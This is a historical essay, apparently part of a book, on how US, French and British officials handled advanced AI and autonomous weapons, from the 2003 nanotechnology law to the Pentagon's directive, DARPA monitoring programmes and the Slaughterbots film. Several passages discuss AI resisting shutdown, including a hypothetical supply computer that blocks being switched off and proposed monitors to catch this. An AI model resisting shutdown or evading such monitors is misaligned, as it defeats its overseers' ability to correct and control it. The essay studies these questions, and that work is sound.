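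Colvin and Sherman agreed more than this suggests. Colvin supported reserving about five per cent of the nanotechnology budget for research on the technology's wider effects, and Sherman praised her for it. That money could have paid both for tests on silver particles and for a few people to study superhuman machines. They disagreed about who should choose the subjects. Colvin wanted nanotechnology researchers to judge which future technologies were plausible, but these researchers had no special knowledge of how AI might develop.

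### How AI entered the bill

Boehlert and Honda's original bill, printed with the hearing, directed the government to address "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention AI. The House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records that when members met on 1 May to amend the text, Sherman proposed adding "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to those concerns. He also proposed a study of safety rules that would cover AI among other subjects. The committee adopted both proposals by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

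| Text | What it told researchers to consider | Separate study of safety or responsible development |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 766 as introduced, 13 February 2003 | Societal and ethical concerns, with no mention of AI | None |
| H.R. 766 as the committee amended it, 1 May 2003 | Also the environment, the enhancement of human performance and "nonhuman intelligence" | Due within six years, with AI as one of seven subjects |
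| Public Law 108-153, 3 December 2003 | Ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the enhancement of human intelligence and AI "which exceeds human capacity" | Due by 10 June 2005, with AI as one of six subjects |

Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas also proposed the five per cent fund, but the committee voted it down. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) put the bill's total at $2.36 billion over three years, so the fund would have come to about $118 million. The article also reports that members argued over whether Congress should fix an amount at all, so some who voted against the fund may have taken the subject seriously. Dana Rohrabacher of California had raised a different objection at the hearing, warning that panels of social scientists would slow down engineers and give a platform to "the very nuts" who opposed new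 technology.

The committee was willing to add Sherman's words to the bill but would not reserve money for them. It accepted a cheaper proposal from Sherman and Bell requiring the government to report each year how much it spent on societal and ethical concerns.

The full House debated the bill on 7 May. According to the Congressional Record (2003), Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, said some of the worries belonged more to "the realm of science fiction" and contrasted them with the "very real issues" of nanoparticles. The House passed the bill by 405 to 19, according to ProPublica. In November both chambers agreed on a Senate version, S. 189, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December.

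Between May and November, somebody replaced "nonhuman intelligence" with "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The committee had already finished its report, so the report cannot show who made the change. Sherman brought the subject into the House bill, but he may not have written the phrase that became law. The new phrase is narrower, since "nonhuman intelligence" could have covered a genetically engineered animal, but it describes more clearly the kind of machine that had worried Good and Vinge.

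### What Public Law 108-153 required

The final law, the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), mentions AI in two places. Section 2(b)(10) tells the national nanotechnology programme to make sure that the concerns in the table "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". The programme had to do this in four ways:

1. Set up research to identify the concerns, and publish the results widely.
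2. Require the new nanotechnology research centres to include work on them.
3. Combine this work with the technical research as far as possible.
4. Hold regular public discussions, for example through panels of citizens.

Section 5(c) ordered a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies for its "responsible development". The first subject listed was self-replicating machines, and the last, in paragraph 6, was the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, was to conduct the study as part of a wider review of the programme.

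The law set no limit on AI research. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies but reserved none of it for studying AI. Section 2(b)(10) did not require a separate project on each concern, so an official could have complied by funding only projects on nanoparticles and privacy.

It also dealt with superhuman AI only as a possible result of nanotechnology. The law would not clearly apply if programmers created such an AI by writing better software for ordinary computers. It could be read more broadly, because Kurzweil had told the committee that the parts of ordinary computer chips were already small enough to count as nanotechnology by some definitions. An agency could have used that reading to justify studying how to control intelligent machines, but the law did not require any agency to do so.

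### The study that declined the question

The National Research Council published its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006, after the deadline. In the preface, the committee said it had discussed "the more futuristic aspects of nanotechnology", including its use in developing AI. It decided that assessing whether such topics needed standards or guidelines would be "premature and speculative at best". It would deal with "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", which in practice meant mainly health, safety and the environment.

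The committee had good reasons for this decision. It had a very broad task and chose subjects on which at least some reliable data existed, and nobody had data on superhuman machines. Its 23 members came largely from materials science, medicine, engineering and business, although one worked for a robotics company. They were well placed to advise on nanoparticles but had little basis for telling Congress how to control a machine more intelligent than they were, and a confident answer from them might have been worse than no answer.

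But Congress had asked whether AI needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The committee could have replied that AI did not yet need standards, and that a strategy might begin by asking AI researchers which developments to watch for. It could also have said that it was the wrong group to ask. By contrasting "real" with "perceived" risks, the committee implied that it had assessed the danger and found it imaginary, though it said in the same paragraph that it had chosen not to assess it.

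The preface also described AI as one of several topics "popularized in science fiction". Fiction had helped bring machine intelligence before the committee in 2003, but three years later the association with fiction made the subject easier to set aside. Colvin had wanted nanotechnology researchers to decide which futures deserved study. The review roughly followed that method and left out AI.

The passage about AI "which exceeds human capacity" was still in the law in 2023, when ChatGPT was already in wide use. That year, the president's science advisers recommended that Congress end or revise the act. Repealing the whole act would also remove the passage.

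### What Sherman kept and what he changed

Sherman repeated the warning in 2005, when he told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that engineers were about three decades from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than any person. He quoted that prediction when he spoke there again on 14 June 2026 (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). He said someone had advised him not to mention AI, but he had already done so in the same room in 2005.

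He repeated a remark that Peterson had made to his committee in 2003, without naming her, that a picture of the future that looks like science fiction may be wrong, but one that doesn't is certainly wrong. This is a fair reason not to dismiss an idea just because a novelist had it first, but it doesn't help anyone choose between science-fiction futures. Sherman admitted as much when he told the graduates that they would live in a science-fiction film but "we just don't know which one".

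His view of where the danger comes from changed very little. In 2003 he told The Hill that genetic engineers start with living material that is "inherently self-aware and ambitious", whereas nobody knew whether a computer could be either. He said a computer would not be ambitious "unless a computer demands to be paid minimum wage". In 2026 he said evolution explained the difference. Creatures that did not care about surviving died out, so even the smallest insect resists being taken apart, while the most powerful computers did not seem to mind being unplugged. He hoped that AI "may remain a tool and not become a creature".

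The argument is a good answer to the assumption that intelligence always brings ambition. But a machine could resist being switched off without caring about its own existence or having evolved a survival instinct. The supply computer in the imaginary defence minister's paper would block a shutdown only because it had been instructed to keep supplies moving.

Sherman also told the graduates about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His summary, in which a self-aware AI would find people "annoying and threatening" and get rid of them, is closer to the film's portrayal of HAL than to the book. The book's main argument, which does not depend on the AI being annoyed or self-aware, is that developers cannot reliably choose what a very capable AI will want, and that it would probably use up the things people need to live while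 pursuing some aim of its own.

His proposals changed much more than his explanation. In 2003 he wanted money for research on ethics and society. In 2008 he held hearings on whether the nuclear non-proliferation treaty could be a model for controlling these technologies. By June 2026 he had introduced a bill to fund research on a "small box on top of the big box". The small box would monitor the AI, the big box, for self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct and self-direction, and prevent them from developing. He complained that people were spending trillions of dollars on making AI more powerful and "basically nothing" on keeping it controllable. "Basically nothing" is an exaggeration, since AI companies and governments do pay for safety research, but the imbalance is real.

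Sherman passes the tests of hearing the warning, taking it seriously and acting on it more clearly than almost any other legislator of his time. On the remaining test, he could explain why greater intelligence would bring power, but he was less clear about how a machine would come to use that power against people. This matters for the design of his small box, because a monitor that checked for attempts to avoid shutdown would catch the supply computer, whatever its reason for resisting, while one that checked only for self-awareness or ambition would probably miss it.

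## The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules grew out of trouble with machines much simpler than the smarter-than-human ones researchers were asked to consider under the 2003 nanotechnology law. On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, the first policy any country had published on autonomous weapons. The directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does one or the other.

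### The Patriot missiles that hit friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them and picks out threats. In one mode an operator has to approve each shot, while in another the computer fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, and killed both of its crew. The British board of inquiry reconstructed what happened:

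1. The Tornado descended towards its base. The device that should have identified it as friendly did not reply, probably because of a power failure.
2. The Patriot computer checked the aircraft's path against its rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado fitted them.
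3. The battery had no link to the wider air-defence network, so its crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's.
4. The crew believed that a missile was coming at their own radar. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system, so having a human in the loop did not save the Tornado.

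On 2 April another battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the computer was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as they were ready.

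The Defense Science Board, which had endorsed DARPA's battlefield computers in 1984, reported on Patriot in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but that in this war the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every flight had passed a battery and the computer had misclassified only one in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Even with so few errors, the computer would have been dangerous to trust, because real attacks were so rare that nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

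### How the Pentagon came to write a policy

Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive. In his account, people in the Pentagon disagreed about whether anyone was allowed to build an autonomous weapon, and developers had no procedure for finding out until the group wrote one. The group left out cyber weapons because its members feared that bringing in more officials and arguments might prevent any policy at all, not because they thought cyber weapons were unimportant.

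The Defense Science Board published a study of autonomy in July 2012, four months before Carter signed the directive. *The Future of Destruction* (Nichols, 2018), an article on a Pentagon-sponsored website, quotes the study's definition of autonomy as a capability that lets parts of a system run themselves "within programmed boundaries". The board complained that the word, which JASON would also discuss in 2017, made people imagine computers taking uncontrolled action. The board stressed that people supervise every such system at some level. It advised the Pentagon to ask which decisions a machine makes and which a person makes, instead of grading machines by how autonomous they are.

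### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." This category includes systems that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that a person has selected, although it may guide itself to them.

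Under the directive, a drone is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it to destroy four tanks that she has picked out on a screen. It is autonomous if she sends it to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, because she has chosen only the type of target and the drone chooses the individual tanks. The 2023 version states explicitly that a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group".

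Commanders and operators of any of these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The weapons must go through realistic testing, including a search for unexpected behaviour in complicated surroundings, and be tested again whenever the software changes. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions off.

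The directive's stated aim is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that the operators did not mean to attack, less likely and less harmful. These failures can come from broken parts, bad code, enemy decoys, problems in how people and machines interact, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had told DARPA much the same thing in 1984.

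Three kinds of weapon could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

Two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other use before formal development and again before the weapon entered service. They had to check the weapon's design, testing, training and legality. If the military need was urgent, they could ask the deputy secretary to waive every requirement except the legal review.

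The second exemption covers systems like Patriot, so although the incidents of 2003 shaped the directive's rules on testing and controls, the type of weapon involved did not need the extra review. The exemption is reasonable because a base under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the armed forces had used such defences for decades. But the same shortage of time prevented the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado from checking what was on their screen.

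### Why people think it requires a human in the loop

Campaigners for a ban were among the first to misread the policy. *New US policy*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign, says the directive requires a human always to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. Nichols, arguing from the opposite side, makes the same mistake when he cites the directive as proof that the Pentagon follows the human-in-the-loop principle. Neither the phrase nor the requirement appears in the directive's policy section. A lethal autonomous weapon could lawfully enter service if the reviewers approved it.

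The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American diplomats explained at United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018 that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, and that a person need not control the weapon by hand. The judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where and for how long to use the weapon. An officer who sends an anti-ship missile into an area where she has good reason to expect only enemy warships has exercised a good deal of judgment before the missile selects a target. She has exercised much less if she releases it for a week into a busy shipping lane. The directive sets no threshold for what is appropriate between these two cases, and leaves that decision to the reviewers.

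For some years, the officials responsible for approving autonomous weapons had little to decide. Frank Kendall, who was one of them as an under secretary until 2017, told Scharre that nothing close to an autonomous lethal weapon had come before him.

### The dispute over a ban

Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They argued that a machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, or judge whether an attack would kill too many civilians for its military value. They also asked whom a court could punish if a robot did something that would be a war crime if a person did it. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch noted that such weapons did not yet exist. Campaigners took this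 as a reason to act before armies depended on them.

In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Mark Gubrud (2012) wrote that the policy was at first glance "a stony rejection" of a ban, because it tells commanders to use these weapons under certain guidelines. Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Stop Killer Robots' *US killer robot policy* reproduces an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that was headlined "Full speed ahead".

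The Pentagon replied that the law of war already applies to every weapon, that careful testing would keep out unreliable ones, and that more precise machines could spare civilians. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, added a practical argument in 2015, which Nichols quotes. He believed only humans should decide to use lethal force, but said that during an attack "at machine speeds, we want to have a machine that can protect us".

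Work's argument is convincing for a ship under missile attack, where the alternative may be no defence at all. It is weaker for a machine that hunts for targets over a city, where waiting for a person to decide is usually less dangerous. Relying on testing is open to the objection David Parnas raised in 1985, that nobody can rehearse every trick an enemy might invent. But a ban would be hard to verify. A software update may be enough to let a drone that needs human approval fire without it, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside.

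The campaigners' main concerns were harm to civilians, accountability and the morality of letting a machine kill. An army could address all of these serious concerns and still lose control of events if its machines reacted to an enemy's machines faster than either government could follow.

### General Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "terminator conundrum" at the Brookings Institution in January 2016, and journalists repeated the phrase widely. In the Terminator films a military computer becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity, so Selva sounded as if he was worried about a machine uprising.

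In the passage that Nichols quotes, Selva imagined a vehicle that could kill and had an intelligence of its own, unlike one programmed to stay between the lines on a road. He asked how the armed forces would document and understand such a machine, and how they would "know with certainty what it's going to do". His conundrum was that the abilities that would make the machine useful would also make it hard to predict.

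He came closer to the film at a Senate hearing in July 2017. He said he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life, and argued for keeping the ethical rules of war to avoid unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". He took the danger seriously, but in these remarks he did not explain how a robot would escape control. His earlier question suggests that he was thinking of unpredictable robots rather than robots with ambitions.

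The Defense Science Board had by then published a second study of autonomy, in June 2016. The board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, partly because rivals would adopt it too. Its list of obstacles to trusting the machines included learning systems whose behaviour changes, and people and machines that do not understand their common goals. The second obstacle resembles the problem of a misspecified goal, but the board treated it as a teamwork problem to be solved with better design and training. It did not ask what might happen if a highly capable machine pursued the wrong goal.

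### What DARPA did about AI it could not trust

In 1983 DARPA argued that expert systems were not black boxes because they could list the rules behind a conclusion. The neural networks that replaced them learned from examples and contained millions of numbers that nobody could read as rules. They worked much better, but they could not explain their conclusions as DARPA had promised expert systems would.

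The agency's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to recover it. Eleven research teams looked for ways to show why a learning system had produced a particular output, so that users would know when to trust it. For example, a program that labels a vehicle as a tank might highlight the parts of the photograph that led to the label. An analyst can have some confidence in the program if it highlights the gun, but if it highlights the muddy field, it may have learned to identify tanks by the mud they are usually photographed in.

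David Gunning, who started the programme, and his colleagues reviewed its results in 2021. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, which helped most when the AI was wrong. But explanations took effort to read and could make people perform worse, and no one method suited every user and task. Explanations could help an analyst with an hour to spare, but a Patriot crew with one minute might have been better off with a simple warning that the computer was unsure.

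DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2018 and was planned to last about four years, dealt with machines that keep learning or meet new conditions after testing. DARPA wanted safety evidence that engineers could keep updating, and monitors that would watch a system as it ran. One team used a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. A separate monitor checked whether the network's output was still reliable, and a simpler controller could slow or stop the aircraft if it was not. The programme produced tools and demonstrations of this sort for vehicles with narrow jobs, but an aircraft in combat may not be able to stop safely as one on a runway can.

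DARPA's best-known public statements on AI in those years were about the technology's limits and hardly touched on existential danger. John Launchbury, who ran its information office, described learning systems in a 2017 talk as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". His example was a program that captioned a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat. Arati Prabhakar, the agency's director until January 2017, also warned that such programs make mistakes no person would make. These were fair descriptions of the technology, but they treated incompetence as the source of trouble and gave no reason to study machines that might be too capable.

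### Accidents, escalation and goals

On accidents, the officials responsible for the directive pass all four tests. They knew of actual deaths, took them seriously, could describe in detail how such deaths happen, and issued binding rules.

They also understood escalation, though the directive covers it only indirectly, by trying to prevent the first mistaken shot. Scharre later compared escalation to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and back up within an hour. Two countries' autonomous weapons might react to each other in the same way. If one drone wrongly detects an attack and fires, the other side's drones return fire, and the two countries may be in a battle before anyone has chosen to fight. No authority could suspend the fighting the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

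Where the 2012 directive explains "loss of control", it means control passing "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, rather than a machine pursuing goals of its own. Some passages use the phrase without explaining it. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement does cover a misspecified goal, because it depends on whether the operators meant to attack the target. It would include a weapon that destroyed an ambulance because its instructions rewarded destroying vehicles.

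But the directive relies on operators being able to switch systems off, and it does not tell testers to check whether a system might get around that. This was reasonable for the weapons of 2012, because a missile-defence computer could not plan to stay on. Scharre gave a chapter of his 2018 book to AGI and superintelligence, so at least one drafter had considered the subject by then.

A 2017 Department of Homeland Security report on AI included the sentence "Robots could kill mankind, and it is naive not to take the threat seriously". Nichols quotes it beside Selva's conundrum. The sentence is more alarming than anything in the directive but much less informative, because it gives no detail about which robots could do this or why they would.

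### The 2023 revision and the order to rewrite it

The Pentagon amended the directive in May 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023), the core of the directive was unchanged. The review took place amid new technology and changes to the department's organisation, and the announcement does not mention chatbots.

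The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) added several safeguards. Systems that use AI must follow the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020, one of which is that people can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, and a new working group advises the reviewers.

Other changes loosened the rules. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles no longer need senior review. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, although another paragraph still requires one. Under the new text, minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". The directive still did not cover cyber systems, but Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop that other policies did. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon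 was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must allow "any lawful use" of it. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. In April the armed forces revised their guidance on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new guidance states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the article's reporters that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions. That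 may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

President Donald Trump then ordered a rewrite. His memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. His office's list of questions included how the new version would prevent friendly fire, which had killed the Tornado's crew 23 years earlier.

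It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin work by October 2027, but did not mention a new directive.

Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 Congress's auditors published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems once they were in use. The office that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI was allowed ten employees but had three in February.

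## Fiction writers working for armed forces, and tests of fiction's influence

The officials who drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive had real accidents to learn from. Armed forces have also tried to prepare for disasters that have not happened by asking fiction writers to invent them. These commissioned stories have a reader in government from the start, whereas earlier fiction reached officials partly by luck. Reagan watched *WarGames* the year before he signed NSDD-145, and *Prey* was a recent bestseller when a House committee took up nanotechnology.

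### Volunteers from SIGMA

Arlan Andrews, an engineer and science-fiction writer who had worked in the White House science office, founded the group SIGMA in 1992. Its members, many of them trained in science or engineering, offered federal agencies free advice. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security invited several of them to a conference in Washington, including Greg Bear, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Members mostly gave talks and answered officials' questions instead of writing stories to order, so there is no collection of SIGMA scenarios to search for AI disasters. No rule or purchase is known to have come from their advice.

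Niven and Pournelle may have had more influence in the early 1980s, when they belonged to a private council that urged the Reagan administration to pursue missile defence. Members later claimed some credit for the president's missile shield, although the physicist Edward Teller and others were also lobbying for it. If the claim is right, science-fiction writers helped promote a system whose software David Parnas thought nobody could trust.

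### Marines and threatcasters

On 3 February 2016 the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, held a one-day workshop in which 18 service members planned stories with the novelists Max Brooks, August Cole and Charles Gannon, who each led a group. Uphaus-Conner (2016), in *Narrative of the future developed at Science Fiction Futures workshop*, reported 72 applications, though other accounts give 74 or 84. The Corps chose the settings in advance and left the events to the writers. One group imagined the world the Corps considered most likely between 2030 and 2045, and the others worked on two alternatives taken from its official forecast.

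Futurism's *Science Fiction Futures* describes the three finished stories, which are about a water shortage, a civil war in Taiwan and an engineered weapon. In the imagined 2035, Marines would be fighting in the huge cities of Southeast Asia against terrorists, the Chinese mafia and companies that controlled the desalination of water. They would have autonomous robots and powered suits, and would probably still be wearing masks from 2022. The robots in the stories are equipment and don't cause the disasters.

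Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Kirchner, who worked on forecasting at the laboratory, said the stories would feed into war games, experiments and decisions about the shape of the force. His commander, Brigadier General Julian Alford, wanted every new concept to begin with a short story, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines study sci-fi to plan for future battlefield needs* (2017). Lieutenant Colonel Dan Schmitt, another officer at the laboratory, said in Defense News' *Marines, sailors pen sci-fi stories to help plan for future wars* (2017) that the writing was probably not world-class but was "incredibly useful" because it came "from warriors to warriors". In these remarks, none of the officers named a plan or purchase that had changed because of a story.

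The Army Cyber Institute at West Point used a more systematic method called threatcasting. It worked with Arizona State University and Brian David Johnson, a futurist who had been at the chipmaker Intel. A threatcasting workshop goes roughly like this:

1. Specialists brief soldiers, engineers, academics and business people on trends that could matter in ten years.
2. Small groups each invent a person living in a particular place ten years ahead, and describe an attack as that person experiences it.
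3. The group works out what the attacker would have needed in order to succeed.
4. It then works back to the present, listing what defenders could do to prevent the attack and which warning signs they could only watch for.
5. Analysts compare the groups' stories and look for dangers that recur.

The institute turned some of the results into comics for soldiers. Johnson's method serves government better than an ordinary short story does, because its third and fourth steps require the account of cause and effect that Congressman Wu had asked for in 2003. The AI in these workshops was mostly a weapon that someone controlled. One report from 2017 is titled *The New Dogs of War: The Future of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence*. The workshops produced recommendations and teaching material, but it is hard to connect any of them to an Army order or a budget.

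### The French Red Team

France's arrangement was larger and lasted longer. In the summer of 2019 the defence ministry's innovation agency agreed with the military staff and two other directorates to form a "Red Team", according to a record of the Assemblée nationale. About ten science-fiction authors, screenwriters and artists made up the team, and scientists advised them. Université PSL in Paris ran it for the ministry. In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who worked for the project, the university and the agency respectively, explained that armed forces have to plan far ahead because weapons take a long time to develop, and that people who try to predict the future make a great many mistakes.

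The authors wrote scenarios set between 2030 and 2060. A "Blue Team" of officers, weapons engineers and international relations specialists then worked out how France might respond. Emmanuel Chiva, the agency's director, described this division of work in a January 2022 interview that SDQuébec (2022) reposted. In the Ministère des Armées' *La Red Team Défense dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces* (2022), he said that the programme was "not a gadget" and that he wanted the authors to invent societies, armies and weapons that the ministry would not have thought of.

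The team first presented its work in December 2020. The early scenarios had titles such as "P-Nation" and "Barbary Pirates 3.0". In the following season, *Chronique d'une mort culturelle annoncée*, by Tournay, Genefort and Lucazeau, described people living in digital bubbles that each show a different version of reality. An army therefore has trouble persuading everyone in a city that there is an emergency. People lose touch with events through technology they chose because they liked it, not through a robot attack, so the story is closer to Samuel Butler's essay than to *R.U.R.* It is about information technology in general more than about AI.

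Senior people heard the stories. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Menaces du futur* (2023), Chiva attended as head of French arms procurement when the team presented its third season at the Banque de France on 29 June 2023, with scenarios about conflict in space and instant access to skills for everyone. Outsiders cannot check whether he or anyone else changed a weapons programme as a result, because Université PSL describes part of the work as strictly confidential.

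Measuring success is also difficult for a deeper reason, which is that a successful warning would be harder to identify than a failed one. *The French army's Red Team program* explains that the stories are meant to make officers act early so that the imagined dangers never come true. If a scenario about pirates persuades the navy to guard a port and no pirates come, the story may have prevented an attack, or nobody may have planned one.

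Britain tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory hired August Cole, who had worked with the Marines, and P. W. Singer, his co-author on two novels about future war. The government page for their *Stories from the Future*, published in February 2023, includes a disclaimer that the stories are not predictions and that the Ministry of Defence does not endorse the views in them. Such a disclaimer frees writers to be unconventional, but it also lets a department publish a frightening idea without deciding whether it is true.

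### Why the stories needed an enemy

Most of the published work from these programmes is about hostile people with new tools, partly because of how governments put the question. The French ministry asked for threats to France and its interests, and the Army Cyber Institute asked how somebody might attack. These are natural questions for an armed force, and they lead writers to invent an attacker.

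A story in which the army's own supply computer blocks a shutdown would fit such a request badly, because it has no enemy to defeat. Weapons engineers like those on the Blue Team would still be good readers for it, since they could check real systems for the same fault. Some of the confidential French scenarios may have been like this. The public ones gave officials a lot of practice in thinking about deliberate misuse of technology, but very little in thinking about a misspecified goal.

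### *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations

Campaigners against autonomous weapons used fiction too. In November 2017 they showed *Slaughterbots*, a film less than eight minutes long, to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had made it with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from advanced technology.

The film opens with the head of a company launching a new product, a drone small enough to sit in his palm, with cameras, facial recognition and three grams of explosive. It flies to a dummy and blows a hole in the dummy's forehead. He says a larger drone can carry a swarm of these and blast openings in walls for them. He adds that 25 million dollars will buy enough to kill half a city, "the bad half", and that buyers only have to describe the people they want killed.

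News reports then show that such drones have killed senators from only one party inside the US Capitol, and nobody can say who sent them. Later a mother is on a video call with her son, a student who has been sharing a political video exposing wrongdoing. Drones break into his university and kill him and other students who had shared the video, apparently having picked their targets from social media. At the end Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the necessary technologies already exist and only need combining.

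The film shows how autonomy could turn a small weapon into a means of mass killing without any drone rebelling or malfunctioning. If a soldier has to aim every weapon, an attacker who wants to kill 10,000 people needs many soldiers, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plan. A machine that finds its own targets removes this limit, so a few people could kill as many as they had drones for. An official could repeat this explanation after watching the film once.

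Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive, replied within weeks in *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that the film depended on four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill large numbers of people, that there would be no good defence, that governments would fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise an attack on this scale. He thought these ranged from doubtful to fanciful. Russell and his colleagues answered in the same magazine. Scharre's objection is a fair one to fiction in general, because a story can show how one event might lead to another, but viewers cannot tell from it how likely each step is. If the four assumptions were independent and each had an even chance, all four would hold only about one time in 16. The danger would remain even so, since an attack much smaller than the film's would still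 be terrible. The Geneva meeting did not produce a ban.

### Measuring what "killer robots" did to opinion

Supporters of autonomous weapons accused the campaign of frightening the public with images from films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter examined the accusation in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading campaigners at length and attended important campaign events as a participant to find out how science fiction entered their work. Her sources include "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", a piece by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, which shows that campaigners were willing to use a popular film to attract attention to a treaty.

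This kind of research can show what people said to one another and how they used a story, but not how much difference the story made, because there is no similar campaign without science fiction to compare. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that Americans supported a ban campaign about equally whether it was called the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. The name did seem to affect how the press covered the subject.

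Kevin Young and Carpenter then ran a survey experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science-fiction films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also compared the phrase "killer robots" with more neutral wording.

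Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of the films. The effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers. In an open-ended survey, few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

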